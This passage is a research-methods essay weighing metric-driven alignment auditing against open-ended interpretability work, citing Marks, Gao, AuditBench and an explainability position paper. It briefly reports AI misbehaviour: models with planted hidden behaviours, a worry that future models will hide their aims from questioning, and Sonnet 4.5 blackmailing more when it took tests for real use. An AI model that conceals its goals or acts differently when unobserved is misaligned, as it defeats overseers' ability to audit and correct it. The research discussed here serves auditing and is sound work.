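Four months earlier, *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) had proposed a way to measure progress in finding hidden problems in models. Researchers would build tools for an automated investigator and measure how often it succeeded on a standard set of test models. Researchers who design network architectures already have such a measure, the error in predicting text for a given amount of computation, which they all try to lower. Without a shared measure, Marks argued, a few influential people decide what counts as progress, and newcomers don't know what to work on.

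Ngo called a "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. In his view, the greater an advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. For example, nobody could have listed the problems in biology that evolution would explain without nearly having the theory already. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than optimize a proxy someone else designed. He also thinks bad metrics are worse than none, because they mislead people.

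Google DeepMind's experience with autoencoders supports that last point, since reconstruction error kept improving while the team learned little. Other measurable tasks revealed the problem, however, so the experience doesn't show that all metrics mislead. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and asked critics to explain what was wrong with this one. He added that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to prove an insight. For example, the physicists of 1945 showed that they understood the atom by making a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

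Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt raised more specific doubts about the proposal. Roger expected a given method to find a given hidden problem either almost always or almost never, so raising the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would matter little. He thought the difficult and valuable part was building good test models. Marks estimated that the first test model had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months. Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply questioning them works better now than he expects it to later.

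Sheshadri and colleagues have since tried a version of the proposal with AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours. They found that some tools worked on their own but didn't help the investigator, which supports Marks's view. But the most successful tool got the suspect model to talk rather than reading its activations, which is what Greenblatt's worry would predict. Szablewski and colleagues' results give further reason to doubt that a higher success rate would carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. The middling average success rates don't refute Roger, because the same averages could come from a mix of models that are nearly always solved and models that almost never are.

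### Understanding as a separate goal

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from 2026, objects that proxy tasks make interpretability compete on the wrong terms. Methods that read a model's internals take more work than the simpler methods researchers compare them with. Researchers then keep whatever improved the metric, even if something else taught them more about the model. The post gives the example of natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Their developers acknowledge that the description can include things the activations don't contain. Such a method might improve a safety metric without giving a trustworthy account of what the model was thinking.

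The objection applies most strongly to proxy tasks that reward only better performance. Google DeepMind partly avoids it by treating a contribution to understanding differently from a new method. For example, researchers it supervised suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use skills it already has, such as going back over a mistake. They had the model without that training write the text, and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result supports their explanation whether or not another method would have found it with less effort.

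*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding models, which Google DeepMind gave up. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on very different future models.

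Gao agrees that a healthy field needs feedback, but he would measure understanding more directly. If researchers claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, produces some behaviour, they can disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. They can also replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and measure how much worse the model becomes. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to the stricter ones.

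Gao sees progress on these measures. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be simple enough for this, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because a person can't hold that much detail in mind, and Gao accepts that it may be impossible. Google DeepMind would still judge such work by what it enables people to do.

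### Exploring first and testing last

According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team at Anthropic starts with an interesting question or behaviour, tries many things until it understands what is happening, and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. This approach fits neither position neatly. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model treat its tests as real use, and found that it blackmailed people more in them. In another project, the researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate.

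This practice reduces the effect of Goodhart's law, because researchers don't spend months raising a score on the final task. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, aiming for more blackmail would have ruined the measurement, since the purpose was to learn how much the model misbehaved when it didn't recognize a test. But a researcher who picks the task after the discovery can pick one that makes the discovery look good. A second test on new models or prompts would help. Google DeepMind also cautions that the team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where much is left to discover, so other researchers may need stricter limits on exploration.

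### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) raise a different complaint in their position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They argue that researchers keep inventing explanation methods before anyone has settled what the explanations are for. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77 per cent as proposing new methods, but only 11 per cent as containing a formal definition of their goal and 11 per cent as including a user study. The team checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 22, so these figures are approximate.

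They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters found the methods significantly or moderately helpful, but 44.1 per cent didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. People who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer. Buçinca and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of usefulness.

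Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating an automatic metric, such as sparsity, as a hypothesis. Researchers should first show that it predicts how well people do a particular task with the explanation, and only then use it as an easier substitute. They agree with Google DeepMind about usefulness but demand more evidence for the proxy. They exempt research that aims to understand networks scientifically, so their argument doesn't count against Gao's project.

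They also consider the objection that deep learning advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of why. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the measurable accuracy of its predictions, while explainability has no such signal. If they are right, finding trustworthy proxies should come before most work on new methods.

### Evidence that would favour each side

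Some results would favour letting proxy tasks guide most research:

- The methods that do best on current models also do best when researchers repeat the task on later ones.
- Simple methods continue to match more elaborate ones, including on tasks that nobody used to develop them.

Other results would favour more open-ended work:

- A method that did badly on proxy tasks later solves an important problem that simpler methods can't.
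- Scores on a proxy rise while results on new tasks with the same goal stay flat.
- A detailed account of a network's workings reveals a mistake in what researchers had concluded from its behaviour.

The evidence since December 2025 is mixed. The activation-reading tools failed in Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation, which supports Google DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Two of those tools describe activations in words, so their failure also shows that a proxy task can expose the weakness that worries critics of such tools. But someone who shares Gao's view could reply that the tools are immature and that abandoning them now would be a mistake. Gao's simpler circuits are progress by his own measures, though he doesn't cite a practical problem they have solved.

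None of these results shows whether a ranking of methods holds from one generation of models to the next, the question that matters most for Google DeepMind's argument. Anthropic could test this by comparing subtraction, autoencoders and newer tools on each of the several models it has released since Sonnet 4.5, to see whether the method that performed best in 2025 still does.
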